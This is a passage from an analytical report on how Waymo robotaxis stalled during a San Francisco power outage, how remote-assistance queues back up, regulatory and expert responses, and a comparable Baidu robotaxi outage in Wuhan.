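| Delay to one ambulance | 40 min | SFMTA |
| Delay to one public transit vehicle | 41 min | SFMTA |

The CPUC's definition covers any stop of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, so the 1,593 stops are not a count of failures at dark signals. Waymo notes that its total may also include waits in ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been more than four crossings for each stop.

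But a vehicle that eventually drives on can still cause harm while it is stopped. One Waymo vehicle blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire, and another blocked a crew heading for a burning building. So the length of each stop matters as much as the number of stops. Waymo would not tell the March hearing how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

### How a backlog forms

Remote assistance can work well every day and then fail within minutes, as a simple queue with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 vehicles are driving in the area and each asks for help once every 40 minutes, or 20 requests a minute in total. If 40 staff each take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 80 a minute, four times the demand. As long as the vehicles get into difficulty independently of one another, the number of requests varies by only about four or five from minute to minute, and hardly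 any vehicle has to wait.

Then the signals go dark and requests rise to 120 a minute. The staff still clear 80, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute at first, then more slowly because waiting vehicles make no new requests. After about six minutes, 160 vehicles are waiting and a new request waits two minutes in the queue, which meets the time limit in the CPUC's definition of a stoppage.

The backlog eventually levels off at 267 vehicles, when the 533 still moving make only 80 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle. By then a third of the fleet is stopped at any moment, and each stopped vehicle waits more than three minutes for an answer.

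| Situation (invented numbers) | Requests per minute | Staff can clear | Backlog at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | 80 | None |
| Blackout | 120 | 80 | Grows by 40 a minute |
| Blackout, 60 staff instead of 40 | 120 | 120 | No steady growth, but no spare capacity |
| Blackout, half as many vehicles ask | 60 | 80 | None, apart from brief surges |

Each vehicle's request may have been reasonable by itself. The fallback failed because the requests shared a cause, and a company that plans its staffing for isolated difficulties assumes that requests are independent. A monitor has a similar problem if it treats correlated camera frames as independent.

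Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If a remote assistant clears the second vehicle in a line before the first, the second still can't move until the first does. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain.

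It is unclear how short of staff Waymo was. The Voice of San Francisco reports from the hearing that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles in its whole fleet at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. If all 70 assistants worked at once, which is unlikely, there would be one for about every 36 vehicles. Waymo declined to give the actual ratio at the hearing.

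Early on, several experts suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks, leaving vehicles unable to reach remote staff. LightSource reports that a Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm this, but Waymo's January filing mentions only the surge in requests. If lost connections did contribute, hiring more remote staff would not have freed the vehicles that were cut off.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

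Waymo has since made changes to address the queue of remote assistance requests directly. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that vehicles with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

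This should prevent the same backlog, and it costs far less than keeping enough staff for a rare emergency. But it also removes a safety check when junctions are most confusing. Police directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a vehicle that no longer requests confirmation has to recognise an officer's signals by itself. Waymo's November 2026 recall, which concerned people directing traffic by hand, suggests its vehicles could not always do so.

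Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a vehicle software failure. The queue supports this view, because the fleet can block the road even when every vehicle in the queue works as designed. Koopman wants companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, and wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, he also recommends mock disaster drills that city officials can attend.

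Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout was a "novel challenge" and raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address. Koopman calls the failure "entirely foreseeable", and most of the evidence supports Koopman. Waymo's own account mentions smaller outages in which the confirmation requests had caused no trouble, so the company knew that outages generated requests and could have worked out what a larger one would do. The hotline had also failed before, in a June 2025 emergency when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without effective help until the mayor texted Waymo. Waymo was more critical of itself by March 2026, when Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing, "Absolutely we did not perform well," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Cooper promised a line of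 communication that would always be open during large events.

Smith's main criticism concerns definitions. SAE International's J3016 sets no minimum standard for how safe a stopping place must be to count as a minimal-risk condition, and Smith has argued for years that it should. Without one, a company can count a stop in the middle of a junction as a successful fallback. Smith also suggests that a vehicle is arguably Level 3, not Level 4, if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. This point is weaker, because Waymo's remote assistants do not drive the vehicle and so are a poor match for the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 system.

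San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to require joint exercises that test them. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, ODD disclosure, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Its list of issues does not include stoppages or emergency plans.

### A fleet stops in Wuhan

The closest comparison outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across the city. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer put the number of vehicles at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the vehicles did not pull over and that some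 stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

The cause is still uncertain. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that one vehicle played a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue", and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, suspects a breakdown in communication. If that is right, Wuhan was a more basic failure than San Francisco, because Baidu's vehicles may have been unable to carry on, or even leave the lane, without a connection, while Waymo's were mostly waiting for an answer to a question. Brettin and colleagues' rule for remote operation addresses this danger by requiring that a vehicle always be able to complete an adequate minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself.

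Chinese authorities responded more forcefully than those in California. They suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

### No published rate of minimal-risk stops

These incidents don't show how often a minimal-risk stop goes wrong, because there appears to be no published rate of such stops for any robotaxi fleet. The blackout figures come closest. If all 829 vehicles had been in the area for the full 11 hours, they would have spent 9,119 hours there and stopped once every 5.7 vehicle-hours on average. Many were there for less time, so the true rate was higher. But this rate comes from one exceptional day, and the count includes pauses for advice and waits in traffic as well as minimal-risk stops.

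Well-known incidents are also a biased sample. A vehicle that pulls over in a side street doesn't make the news, and even bad stops often leave no public record. San Francisco recorded 42 incidents for a day when Waymo counted 1,593 stops, or about one for every 38 stops. The city warns that its count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. Three stops are known to have hindered the fire service, but without the location and length of the others, nobody outside Waymo can tell how many more nearly did.

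Robotaxi companies already report stoppages to the CPUC every quarter, but Waymo claims its data is confidential, and San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims. If the commission did so, it could publish the number of stops per mile, where they happened and how long they lasted. Someone would still have to review individual stops to distinguish minimal-risk manoeuvres from stops in traffic jams, and Waymo says this review requires experts.
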